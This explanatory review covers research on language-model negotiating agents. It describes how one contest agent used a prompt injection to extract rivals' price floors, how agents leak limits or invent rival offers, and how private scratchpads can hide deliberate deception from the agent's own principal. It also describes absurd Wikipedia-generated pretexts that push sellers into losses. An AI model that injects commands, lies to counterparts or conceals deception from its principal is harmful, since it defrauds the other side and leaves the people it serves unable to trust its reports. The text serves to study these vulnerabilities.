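| Counterpart's subjective value | Bottom 4th percentile | Bottom 12th percentile |

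In both versions the agent claimed a lot of value but received very poor ratings, which kept it from winning overall. Vaccaro and colleagues infer that opposing agents found the encounters deeply unsatisfactory, and compare this with research finding that exploitation damages relationships between people.

A very low average rating is more likely to come from many failed talks than from many resentful partners, because the models' ratings depended mainly on whether there was a deal. Among completed chair deals in the later version, the spread in ratings left over after accounting for warmth and dominance was 0.15 points, compared with 1.14 points across all chair negotiations, including the failures. A single agent out of 197 could still be an exception.

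The injection may not have caused the failed talks. If a counterpart did not reveal its offers, Inject+Voss had instructions to answer every offer with its stock question, never end the conversation, and accept only after the other side had repeated the same offer five times. That routine gives a counterpart good reason to leave, and it may also have won some of the value that the agent claimed. Separating its effects from those of the injection would require an otherwise identical agent without the injection, which a contest among submitted prompts does not provide.

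The value-claimed ranking still roughly answers the break-even question. Average gains across all chair negotiations are about two thirds of average gains in completed deals, and about two thirds of negotiations ended in a deal, so the researchers seem to have counted a failed negotiation as a gain of zero. If the ranking did the same, Inject+Voss gained more from better prices than it lost from failed deals, which made the combined tactic worthwhile for an agent with no interest in its reputation.

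### The agent that won

The overall winner, which MIT Sloan names as NegoMate, took a very different approach. Its prompt required it to write a long analysis before bargaining, covering what its role implied, what each item was worth, which prices it could accept, what the counterpart probably wanted, and which strategy suited the situation. The agent then condensed this into a plan with an opening stance, a schedule of concessions, a target and a bottom line. It also had instructions to let the other side name a price first.

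In the first version of the study, the winning agent reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations, compared with an average of about 68 percent for all agents. The winner ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' subjective value. In the later version, NegoMate ranked first in points earned, second in subjective value and third in value created.

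A written plan is also a liability, because a counterpart that reads it learns more than a single number. The winning prompt had safeguards against this. The later version includes a transcript in which NegoMate sells the chair, with its notes appearing between the messages. The notes include a plan to drop the price to $100 but no lower, and the deal closed at exactly $100. The transcript doesn't show whether the buyer's agent could read the notes or just pushed until NegoMate stopped conceding.

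NegoMate had set itself a private target of $100, well above the seller's floor of $40. Leaking that target would have done less harm than leaking the floor, because a buyer who believed that NegoMate would stop at $100 would not have tried $50.

Vaccaro and colleagues credit the win to chain of thought combined with thorough preparation, which negotiation teachers have long recommended. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one prompt that differed from its rivals in many ways. The prompt included instructions to prepare, look for mutually beneficial solutions and avoid naming the first price, and any of these could have helped. The round robin also paired NegoMate with Inject+Voss. Comparing those matches with NegoMate's other results would be the natural way to look for any effect of its safeguards.

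### Warmth and dominance

To compare the agents more generally, the researchers had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, score every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and sociable, and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive, using competitive tactics and focusing on one's own interest. One researcher independently rated a sample of prompts to check the scores. They then estimated how each trait related to the results while holding the other constant.

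Warm agents closed more deals. In the first version's model of the chair negotiation, the predicted chance of a deal is about 55 percent for an agent that scores zero on both warmth and dominance, and about 73 percent for one that scores 100 on warmth. When they reached a deal, though, warm agents tended to get less out of it, while dominant agents tended to get more.

The later version reports each scenario separately, and the pattern differs between them. The table shows the predicted difference in an agent's own result between a score of 0 and a score of 100. The "all talks" figures include failed talks.

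| | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | +$6 | No clear effect | +$6 | +$8 |
| Job contract | +223 points | −66 points | No clear effect | +56 points |
| Lease | +452 points | −179 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

An agent scoring zero on both warmth and dominance would be expected to earn about 2,140 points from a completed job contract and 2,840 from a completed lease. Warmth therefore lowered the result of a completed deal by roughly 3 percent for the job and 6 percent for the lease, but made up for this by preventing failed negotiations. It did not measurably lower results in the chair negotiation. Dominance improved results in completed deals over the chair and the job but not the lease. Dominant agents also created less joint value in the lease and the job contract, by less than 1 percent.

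Two named agents illustrate the extremes. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to lie, threaten and win at all costs. In one negotiation, a buyer raised its offer for the chair to $125, then went back to $120. The agent, which could have accepted as little as $40, held out for $140, and the buyer left without a deal. "Therapist 2.0", which scored high on both warmth and dominance, was prompted to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to get a better price. MIT Sloan reports that it did well at reaching deals and at claiming value. The two traits seem to contribute separately, since adding a term for their combination to the regressions changed little.

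Agents gained more from facing a warm counterpart than from being warm themselves. When Vaccaro and colleagues added the counterpart's traits to their statistical model, each extra point of the counterpart's warmth raised an agent's result in the chair negotiation by 9 cents, compared with 6 cents for each extra point of its own warmth. The same pattern held for the lease and the job contract. So when a warm agent keeps talks alive, part of the benefit goes to the other agent's principal.

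According to the researchers, being warm rather than ruthless saves deals, but an injection doesn't need to be ruthless in tone. Inject+Voss phrased its command as a polite request. Nothing in the competition rules out a friendly agent that does the same and returns to pleasant bargaining when the injection fails. Such an agent might keep the extracted floors and lose fewer deals.

### How much follows from the competition

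Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The organisers chose it partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests. This suited a contest between prompts, since each entrant's instructions would show in the results, but it may also have made the agents unusually vulnerable to injected instructions. Entrants could practise against the same model that their opponents would use, so an attacker could test an injection and refine its wording. The same injection might fail more often against an unfamiliar model with different training and protections.

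The findings on warmth and dominance rest on much more data than the account of Inject+Voss, but they are correlations. The researchers compared prompts written by different people instead of varying the warmth of one prompt, and a careful entrant might have produced an agent that was both friendlier and better prepared. One entry consisted only of an order to be the worst negotiator possible. GPT-4.5 gave it zero for both traits, so it counts as evidence that cold agents fail, even though its author had asked it to fail.

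The two traits also explain little of the variation in outcomes, at most 4 percent for value claimed, points, value created or subjective value in the later version's main regressions. With so many negotiations, even a small relationship can be statistically significant, but knowing that an agent is warm barely helps predict how its next negotiation will go.

The proposed explanations are even less certain. In the first version, dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions, which the researchers interpreted as extracting information. In the later version, dominant agents hedged slightly more, and dominance had no clear link to asking questions, while warm agents asked more. The two versions may measure these features differently. Either way, the later results don't support the idea that dominant agents gain by asking more questions.

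Warmth may help less with newer models. Warm agents had an advantage because they avoided failed negotiations, in a contest where almost a third of negotiations over the chair ended without a deal. In AgenticPay, where the models date from 2026, far fewer negotiations ran out of time. When failures are rare, an agent gains little by preventing them, but being agreeable could still lead it to accept worse terms in each deal. An agent whose injection fails would also lose less if its counterparts seldom walk away, unless they have learned to recognise injections and leave. How often current models obey injected commands is a separate question and depends heavily on their protections.

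Finally, the competition consisted of single encounters in which no agent remembered an earlier match, so Inject+Voss could try the same message on each opponent without being recognized. A supplier that negotiates with the same buyer every quarter could spot the injections by comparing transcripts and stop dealing with that buyer. Or it could keep trading and instruct its agent to answer the next injection with a false final offer, which would leave the buyer paying more than it had to.

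## Withheld information and what it is worth

An injection is worth trying only because the seller's agent keeps its floor secret. In most negotiations nobody attacks the agent, and the floor stays secret because the agent doesn't mention it. This protects the seller's share of the surplus, but when both sides keep their limits secret, they miss some deals that would have benefited both.

### One sealed offer each

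*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies this problem in a simple negotiation where the buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer. In the standard version, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. Otherwise there is no deal.

Suppose the buyer's ceiling, *v*, and the seller's floor, *c*, are each equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and neither side knows the other's figure. If 1 stands for $100, the chair has *v* = 1 and *c* = 0.6.

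An honest offer is expensive in this game. If the seller always asks for exactly its floor, a bid of *b* succeeds with probability *b*. Successful bids meet an average asking price of *b*/2, so the average price is 3*b*/4. The buyer's expected gain is

*b*(*v* − 3*b*/4)

which is highest at *b* = 2*v*/3. A buyer with a ceiling of $100 that honestly bids $100 expects to gain $25. If it bids $66.67 instead, it loses a third of its deals but expects to gain $33.33.

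The seller has the same reason to ask for more than its floor, and each side then has to allow for the other's exaggeration. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a pair of strategies from which neither side can profitably depart alone:

buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

seller's asking price = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

To check the buyer's formula, note that the seller's asking prices now run evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A bid of *b* in that range succeeds with probability 3(*b* − 1/4)/2, at an average price of 3*b*/4 + 1/16. Multiplying that probability by *v* minus the average price gives the expected gain, which is highest at *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same calculation from the other side gives the seller's formula. (Buyers with ceilings below $25 and sellers with floors above $75 never trade, so their exact offers don't matter.)

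The buyer bids $75 for the chair, the seller asks $65, and they trade at $70. If the buyer's ceiling were $80, the buyer would bid only $61.67. The seller would still ask $65, so they would miss a deal worth $20.

In general, the bid reaches the asking price only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, or $25 on this scale. A positive gain *d* = *v* − *c* has probability density 1 − *d*, so if every worthwhile trade took place, the average surplus would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, or 1/6. Counting only the trades that do take place, the integral starts at 1/4 and gives 9/64, about 84 percent as much.

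Secrecy prevents a larger share of worthwhile deals than the share of surplus it loses. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but 7/32 of all pairs have a positive gain below 1/4 and fail to trade. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals therefore fail, though they are the least valuable ones.

Ausubel and colleagues point out that because the formulas are public, each side can work out the other's limit from its offer. After a failed round, both may know that they have just missed a good deal and want to try again. But if they expect a second round, they have less reason to make a serious offer in the first. The 84 percent therefore depends on a commitment to walk away after a failed round. People find that commitment hard to keep, but software could impose it on two agents.

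### Why no better procedure exists

It might seem that a cleverer procedure, with more rounds or a mediator, could rescue the missing deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can rescue all of them when these conditions hold:

- Each side knows its own limit but has only probabilities for the other's, and the two limits are independent.
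- The possible floors and ceilings fill ranges that overlap, so a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money, which means they are neutral towards risk.
- Either side can refuse to take part, and nobody outside the deal contributes money.

When limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sealed offers achieve 84 percent of the possible surplus, which Ausubel and colleagues show is the most any procedure can achieve.

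The proof depends on how much it costs to make honesty safe. A party has no reason to misstate its limit if its statement can't change the price it gets. One way to arrange this is for the buyer to pay the seller's stated floor, $60, and the seller to receive the buyer's stated ceiling, $100. Both can then tell the truth, but somebody has to supply the missing $40. The organiser could charge entry fees, but fees high enough to cover the shortfall would drive away buyers with low ceilings and sellers with high floors, who expect to gain little from taking part.

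Changing a condition can change the result. If every possible floor lies below every possible ceiling, the parties can trade at a fixed price between the floors and the ceilings. Efficient trade may also be possible when the two limits are correlated. Competition also reduces the loss, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*² with *m* buyers and *m* sellers. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently despite their secrets if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if gains and losses of wealth change their valuations enough. A firm that buys thousands of small items is probably not very averse to risk on any one of them, so it remains close to the original case.

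The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, so even two highly capable agents can't avoid its result by choosing a different one. But it assumes that each side controls what the other learns about its limit, and many language-model agents don't have that control.

### Three ways to lose a secret

An agent can state its limit when the counterpart asks, volunteer it, or reveal it through the pattern of its concessions.

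Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how often agents stated their principal's limit when negotiating with a scripted counterpart in disputes and sales, such as those over refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. Seventeen open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, did so in 2 to 80 percent of episodes, depending on the model. An offer at the limit counted only if the agent also described it as a limit, as in "the lowest we can accept is $425".

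These figures include both answers to questions and volunteered statements. The counterpart used seven tactics equally often, and only one included direct questions about the limit, so a model that revealed its limit in most episodes must often have done so without being pressed for it. A separate tactic planted instructions in the counterpart's message, and the models followed them in 5 to 57 percent of those episodes, but the instructions were to give identity details or an acceptance, not to reveal the limit.

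Liu also tested a rule-based agent that never disclosed its limit, and it obtained on average 70 percent of the surplus available to a faithful agent. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and left the strategy unchanged, the agent obtained nothing. The script guarantees this result, because a counterpart that learns the limit offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. Liu notes that current language models often exploit a known limit less fully, so zero is the worst case.

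The disclosure rates may also be higher than they would be in practice. Liu switched off reasoning in the models that allow it and set gpt-oss to low effort, so agents had little or no room to think before writing to the counterpart.

Older OpenAI models also volunteered their limits. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model negotiate over a house, with a seller's floor of $225,000 and a buyer's ceiling of $235,000. Sellers running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often disclosed their floors early, against their instructions, though the paper gives no rate. GPT-4.1-mini's median sale price was $225,000, which left the seller with none of the surplus. Leaks may explain this, but in the prompts the researchers published for variants of the exercise, the buyer has a target price of $225,000, so a buyer could also have reached that price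 just by following its instructions.

Offers alone can also reveal a seller's floor. Suppose the seller's agent gives up a quarter of the remaining distance to its floor in each round, and its first three offers are $100, $90 and $82.50. The second concession, $7.50, is three quarters of the first, $10. If concessions keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones will total $22.50, so the buyer can calculate that the offers are approaching $60, which is the floor. If the agent instead concedes toward a private target above its floor, this calculation reveals only the target.

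Few agents concede so regularly, and current models don't seem good at reading such patterns anyway. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against simulated counterparts that move by a similar rule, with random noise and a pace that depends on their urgency and attitude. Each model reported its estimates of the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude as the talks went on. For every frontier model, the combined error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. Misjudged attitudes made up most of that error, so the models may have learned something about the counterpart's limit that isn't visible in the combined error.

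### Knowing what the other side wants

A leak harms the principal only if the counterpart can use what it learns. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents accurate information about the other side. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, negotiated the purchase of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, colour and warranty, and the researchers randomly varied how much each term mattered to each side.

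In some runs, one or both agents received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The same prompt instructed them to use the list to demand something in return for every concession, and never to give away for free what the other side values. Each of the four conditions had 100 negotiations. In the table, 0 means a party does no better than walking away, and 1 means it gets its ideal contract.

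| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is more than three times the margin of statistical error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain. The informed seller also closed fewer deals, so it did even worse than that figure suggests if these averages leave out failed talks, as those in the second experiment do.

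The agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its private reasoning and compared them with the counterpart's five most important terms. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers were right about these terms more than 70 percent of the time. Before any offer, one buyer wrote that it could push on the trade-in value and the down payment because the seller cared little about either.

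The agents failed to ask for enough in return. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without gaining on their own priorities. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost no more for the car than sellers who didn't. The final price followed the first price named much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

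Making agents plan their trades did not improve results among informed agents. In the second experiment, every agent had to name something to concede and something to demand in return before writing its message. Among informed agents, failed talks rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the completed contracts were no more efficient. In one example, the buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a higher trade-in value. The seller replied by offering accessories in exchange for lowering the trade-in value again, which undid the buyer's proposal even though each trade was reasonable on its own.

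The prompts may have encouraged some of this generosity, because they included advice that making a deal was important and that reasonable-seeming offers deserved serious consideration. But both agents had the same advice, so it can't explain why sellers gave away more than buyers. Sellers also failed to profit from their information with DeepSeek-R1, where informing only the seller raised the buyer's result by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. Buyers' behaviour was less consistent across models, as DeepSeek buyers were accommodating and Qwen buyers were not.

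Knowing a counterpart's limit is also different from knowing their priorities, because an agent can use the limit with hardly any strategy, by offering it and waiting. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing a real leak. They compared each model's ordinary results with those of a calculated reference strategy, then gave the model more information and measured how much of the gap closed. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 exact probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude closed only 1 percent of the gap. Giving it the true values closed all of it, and Opus did slightly better than the reference, which is only approximate.

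GPT-4o-mini gained little from either, and 98 percent of its gap remained. The same model ran every agent in the MIT competition, so an entrant who hoped to profit from a leaked limit probably had to write instructions for exploiting it. A stronger counterpart may not need such instructions, so the same leak harms a principal more as the agents on the other side improve.

### When silence becomes a lie

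A seller with no other interested buyer has a good reason to keep quiet about it. If its agent doesn't mention other buyers, the buyer may assume there are some, but the agent has said nothing false. If the agent claims to have a rival offer that its principal never mentioned, it is lying rather than withholding information.

Shah and colleagues report that in the house negotiation, OpenAI's o4-mini invented an outside option 7 percent of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5 percent, compared with 3 percent for people. They list GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini below these models but give no separate figures for them. In further runs, agents invented outside options more often when the researchers removed the description of the house and the prices of similar homes nearby.

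One explanation is that an agent needs a reason for its price and makes one up if its prompt doesn't supply any. A model asked to play a house seller may also invent a second buyer as part of the role, as an improvising actor would. In either case, the buyer pays more because of an offer that doesn't exist. Both explanations suggest that giving the agent true arguments to use would be an easy precaution for principals.

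These percentages are rough because GPT-4.1 labelled the tactics in each message and human reviewers checked a sample, with moderate agreement. The wording also leaves unclear whether 7 percent refers to negotiations or to labelled tactics. If it means negotiations, the difference between the two models is seven cases against five, which could easily be chance. The lower rates also don't prove restraint, because a seller that has already disclosed its floor has little reason to invent a rival buyer.

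### Reasoning in private

An agent has to use its secret information while keeping it hidden. To decide whether $70 is a good offer, the seller's agent must compare it with the $60 floor, and language models often handle such comparisons better when they write them out. If the agent can write only in its message to the buyer, writing out the comparison reveals the floor.

A private scratchpad, like the one Liu, Gu and colleagues give agents in AgenticPay, removes the conflict. The agent can note there that the buyer seems to be in a hurry, choose a target and reject a tempting offer without disclosing any of it. An opponent could benefit from obtaining these notes, which is why the winner of the MIT competition had instructions to protect its own.

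The same privacy can hide an agent's deception from its own principal. If a buyer's agent falsely claims that its account can't send more than $70, a note such as "claim a payment limit to force the price down" would show that the claim was deliberate, but only if someone keeps the notes and reads them. A principal who receives only the final contract doesn't see the deception and takes the low price as a sign of good work.

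Some principals may prefer not to see the notes, since ignorance could be an excuse under a rule like the American one for lawyers. But a system could log the notes for the principal and still hide them from the counterpart.

Even a complete log has limits as evidence. Cosentino and colleagues had to read the sellers' reasoning to show that informed sellers understood the buyer, but those sellers then made offers that didn't follow from that reasoning. A principal who read "push for a higher price" in the notes might be reassured while the agent conceded on price. Notes can help catch a plan to deceive, but notes without such a plan don't show that an agent was honest, and checking them against the offers takes more work than reading either alone.

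### How much to disclose

The case for candour is strongest when a contract has several terms, because openness helps the parties find trades like adding delivery to the chair for a $10 gain. Cosentino and colleagues found that when both Qwen agents knew each other's priorities, their combined result rose from 1.096 to 1.148, about 5 percent, and their contracts came closer to the best available. But the gain went to the buyers, and the sellers did slightly worse than when neither side knew anything about the other. A principal deciding whether to be open cares about its own share, which may shrink even when the total grows.

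An agent can also be candid without giving exact figures. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) compared levels of disclosure with ten models, including several of the newest. In one game, two copies of a model swapped goods, and each agent learned either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued each unit. The table shows what share of the maximum surplus the agents obtained.

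| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did better with rankings than with precise values. Models that could already find good swaps from the rankings had little to gain from precise values, and used them to demand more for themselves. Weaker models seem to have needed the precise values to find a good swap at all.

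The loss is partly due to the rules of the game, which had no money, so an agent could take a larger share only by changing which goods moved. In one negotiation, two agents with rankings exchanged two units of each good and obtained the full surplus. With exact values, one agent got two units for one of its own, which was better for that agent but reduced the total surplus by a quarter. In a contract with a price, the same agent could have kept the efficient terms and charged more, and its greed would have reduced the surplus only if it caused the talks to fail.

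When agents negotiate only a price, the effect of revealing limits also depends on the model. Erdogan and colleagues told some pairs of agents only that a profitable deal existed and told others both sides' exact limits. They scored the outcomes from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split, so selling the chair at $70 scores 0.75 and selling it at $61 scores about 0.1. When pairs could exchange up to six messages, knowing the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. The effect of revealing a limit therefore depends on which model the other side uses, and a principal may have no way of knowing which model that is.

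The experimenters guaranteed that all this information was true, but an agent's own disclosures have no such guarantee. A buyer can pretend to care about delivery, then "concede" on it in exchange for a lower price. If sellers expect this, they will give honest statements less weight too. Software could hold both sides' limits and announce only whether a deal was possible, but principals would then have a reason to enter false limits.

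For a contract with several terms, the evidence supports telling the counterpart which terms matter most while keeping exact values and the price limit private. Knowing the priorities helps both sides find better trades, but doesn't let the counterpart calculate the lowest price the seller would take. If price is the only term, disclosing the limit makes most sense when the bargaining range is probably narrow. If the chair's buyer can pay at most $65, a seller that reveals its $60 floor risks losing at most $5 and may save a deal that two cautious agents would have missed.

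## False pretexts and absurd arguments

A buyer's agent can also push the price down without an injected command or a leaked secret, by claiming the buyer has little money, inventing a defect, or citing a law that doesn't exist.

### Begging

In an early experiment of this kind, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had copies of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 swap goods, divide $100, and haggle over an object that cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer. For each type of game, they told some copies to fake desperation and beg, and paired each with an ordinary copy. They ran 80 games per pairing and report that feigned desperation could raise an agent's payoff by 20 percent.

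Other agents were instructed to be cunning and insult the other side. When dividing the $100, the cunning agents got the larger share in 82 percent of the games that had a winner, whereas ordinary agents in the same position almost never did. But the insults also prevented many deals, so the cunning agents' average payoff was around $49, about the same as without the tactic.

Begging helped sellers less in a later test with models from 2024. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 rounds of the same haggling game with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave agents on both sides different personas.

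| Persona | Average price when buying | Average price when selling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.99 | 47.54 |
| Desperate | 46.74 | 47.50 |
| Competitive | 46.38 | 55.96 |
| Cunning | 47.04 | 55.08 |

Buyers with a desperate persona paid about 4 units less than buyers with no persona, but sellers with a desperate persona gained nothing. Competitive agents did at least as well as desperate ones in both roles, so part of the desperate buyers' advantage may have come from bargaining hard rather than from pleading desperation.

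In one transcript, a desperate seller asks for 80 and begs while coming down to 50. In its private reasoning, the buyer at first dismisses the begging as a tactic, but by the end it concludes from the seller's emotional state that 50 is the seller's true bottom line, although the seller's cost is 40.

Newer models differ in which emotions affect them. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers running on GPT-5-mini conceded more to angry or disgusted buyers but resisted sad and fearful ones, while DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers conceded to sad and fearful buyers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers held their prices best, though buyers that adapted their emotions during the talks could still get them to concede.

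Anger looks much less useful in Luca, Singh and Lepri's *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), where buyers and sellers running on five widely used models negotiated over 350 consumer products. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39 percent of negotiations, compared with 28.91 percent for happy buyers. The buyer's emotion mainly affected whether the talks ended in acceptance or rejection. Telling a buyer to be angry can change its decisions as well as its messages, so a test of anger as manipulation would have to change only the messages.

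### Ordinary lies

False claims can work without being emotional or strange. In the 2023 used-car experiment, Schneider and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to agree when buyers wrongly accused it of a mistake. Buyers also invented faults in the car to justify a discount, and the model followed neither the limit it had been given on the car's value nor its instruction to negotiate hard.

Much newer models still mislead each other about prices, but with less effect. In Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen's *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), copies of the same model bargained over household goods such as rice and soap. In some runs, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only the range containing its counterpart's limit. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

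GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, close to the score for misleading but technically true claims. The uninformed side's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

The informed side still got the worse deal with every model, taking only 28 to 42 percent of the surplus. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, it conceded towards the uninformed side's extreme opening offers. A somewhat gullible agent can therefore still get a good price if it starts far enough from its limit and the liar gives in. When the researchers trained agents to earn more, they got better deals and became less honest, but this doesn't show that lying caused the gains.

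### Tactics generated from Wikipedia

Some of the pretexts that have worked on agents would seem absurd to people. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (May 2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft's AI Frontiers lab described a way to produce such pretexts in bulk. When they asked language models directly for adversarial tactics, they got familiar ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, so they gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, one at a time, and asked for bargaining tactics based on each. This produced about 30,000 tactics, roughly a dozen per article.

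Some articles had an obvious connection to bargaining and others had none. The model used an article on negotiation to develop a tactic in which the buyer treats the goods as hostages and asks for a reasonable ransom. It used one on the mathematical functions inside neural networks to develop a claim that the buyer's payment software cannot go above a certain price. In other tactics, the buyer cites a fictitious treaty that caps the price of coffee, or a climate emergency that will soon make the seller's stock worthless.

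The researchers tested the tactics in a small market with one seller and one buyer. The seller had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so both sides gained at any price between $4 and $8. The agents had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. GPT-5.1 played the buyer, with one of the generated tactics in its instructions.

The table shows what each side would hold after some possible deals, counting cash plus beans at that side's own valuation.

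| Deal | Seller ends with | Buyer ends with |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $30 |
| Five beans at $6 | $50 | $40 |
| Seven beans at $4 | $40 | $58 |
| Ten beans at $3 | $30 | $80 |
| Ten beans at $2 | $20 | $90 |

If the seller accepts $2 a bean for all ten, it gets $20 for beans worth $40 to it. The buyer gains $60, more than twice the $28 it could gain by buying seven beans at $4 each, the best deal it can get in whole beans without the seller taking a loss.

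In 1,000 games between two copies of GPT-5.1 without special tactics, every outcome fell inside the bargaining range. When the buyer used the generated tactics, sellers made a loss in 0.2 percent of games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5 percent with GPT-5.1 and 17.1 percent with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, where some sellers lost nearly everything they had.

The GPT-5.1 result is unlikely to be due to chance. If its sellers also had a 0.5 percent risk of loss in games without tactics, the probability of 1,000 such games without a loss would be about 0.7 percent. The other two models have no comparable baseline, because the only games without tactics were between copies of GPT-5.1. Qwen3-4B might sometimes sell at a loss even to a buyer that uses no tactics, in which case the tactics account for only part of its 17.1 percent.

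### From one deal to many

A loss in one deal out of 200 may sound negligible, but an agent can make 200 deals quickly. If each deal has a probability *r* of ending in a loss, and the deals are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *n* deals is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a loss rate *r* of 0.005 per deal and *n* of 200 deals, the chance of at least one loss is about 63 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is about 33 percent. A Qwen3-4B seller would have an 85 percent chance of at least one loss after ten deals.

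These figures assume that every counterpart uses such a tactic. If only one in ten does, GPT-5.1's chance of a loss in 200 deals falls to about 10 percent. The average cost could also be small. If every loss were as bad as selling ten beans at $2, a 0.5 percent loss rate would cost the seller an average of 10 cents per deal, compared with the $10 it earns by selling five beans at $6. An operator making many small sales could absorb that loss. The risk is much more serious for an agent that can sign a large contract or spend a whole bank balance in a single deal.

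Independence is a bigger assumption, because the same average loss rate over thousands of tactics can arise in very different ways. Each tactic might work about once in 200 attempts, in which case the attacker can do little except keep trying. Or 0.5 percent of the tactics, about 150 out of 30,000, might work almost every time. An attacker could then search for those tactics in private and use only them, and the seller's risk in each deal would be far above 0.5 percent. Repeating the tactics that produced losses would show which is closer to the truth, but the published results are not broken down by tactic.

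### The argument from gaps in training

Huang and colleagues propose an explanation for why absurd tactics succeed where familiar ones fail. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Models learn to resist manipulation from human writing, from people's judgements of what counts as a threat, and from tests in which people try out attacks they can imagine.
2. All three sources mostly cover tricks that work on people.
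3. Tricks that no person would believe are therefore rare in training.
4. When a model meets a trick for which it has learned no response, it falls back on being helpful and goes along with the story.
5. So a model can resist familiar pressure and still give way to an absurd claim.

Some evidence from the study supports the contrast in step 5. The agents resisted extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, and sometimes named the tactic in their private reasoning. The same agents accepted low prices when the buyer gave an absurd pretext, but refused those prices when the buyer simply demanded them. The study gives no success rates for the familiar tactics, so the size of the difference is unknown.

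Step 3 is doubtful for many of the tactics. Claiming that payment software can't go above $2 is a common kind of lie with unusual technical details. Citing a fictitious treaty is an appeal to authority, which the agents supposedly resisted. In another tactic, the buyer laments how painful it is to offer so little, much like the begging that worked on GPT-4.

The real-world example that Huang and colleagues give also involves fairly ordinary fraud. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* got free goods from an AI that ran a vending machine by claiming that they needed a PlayStation for marketing and snacks for a company event, and by showing it forged documents. The researchers think a human seller would have dismissed these claims. But people do fall for forged documents, so the example is weak evidence that models are especially vulnerable to absurd claims.

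The researchers also did not check how people would respond to the generated tactics. Step 2 would be easier to assess if human sellers had played the same coffee game against the same messages.

### Other explanations

A simpler explanation is that assistants are too agreeable in general. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that developers train assistants to be open, accommodating and keen to reach agreement, which makes them poor representatives when interests conflict. They report that leading models often abandon a position after limited resistance. On this view, the seller would concede to almost any persistent buyer, even without the absurd story.

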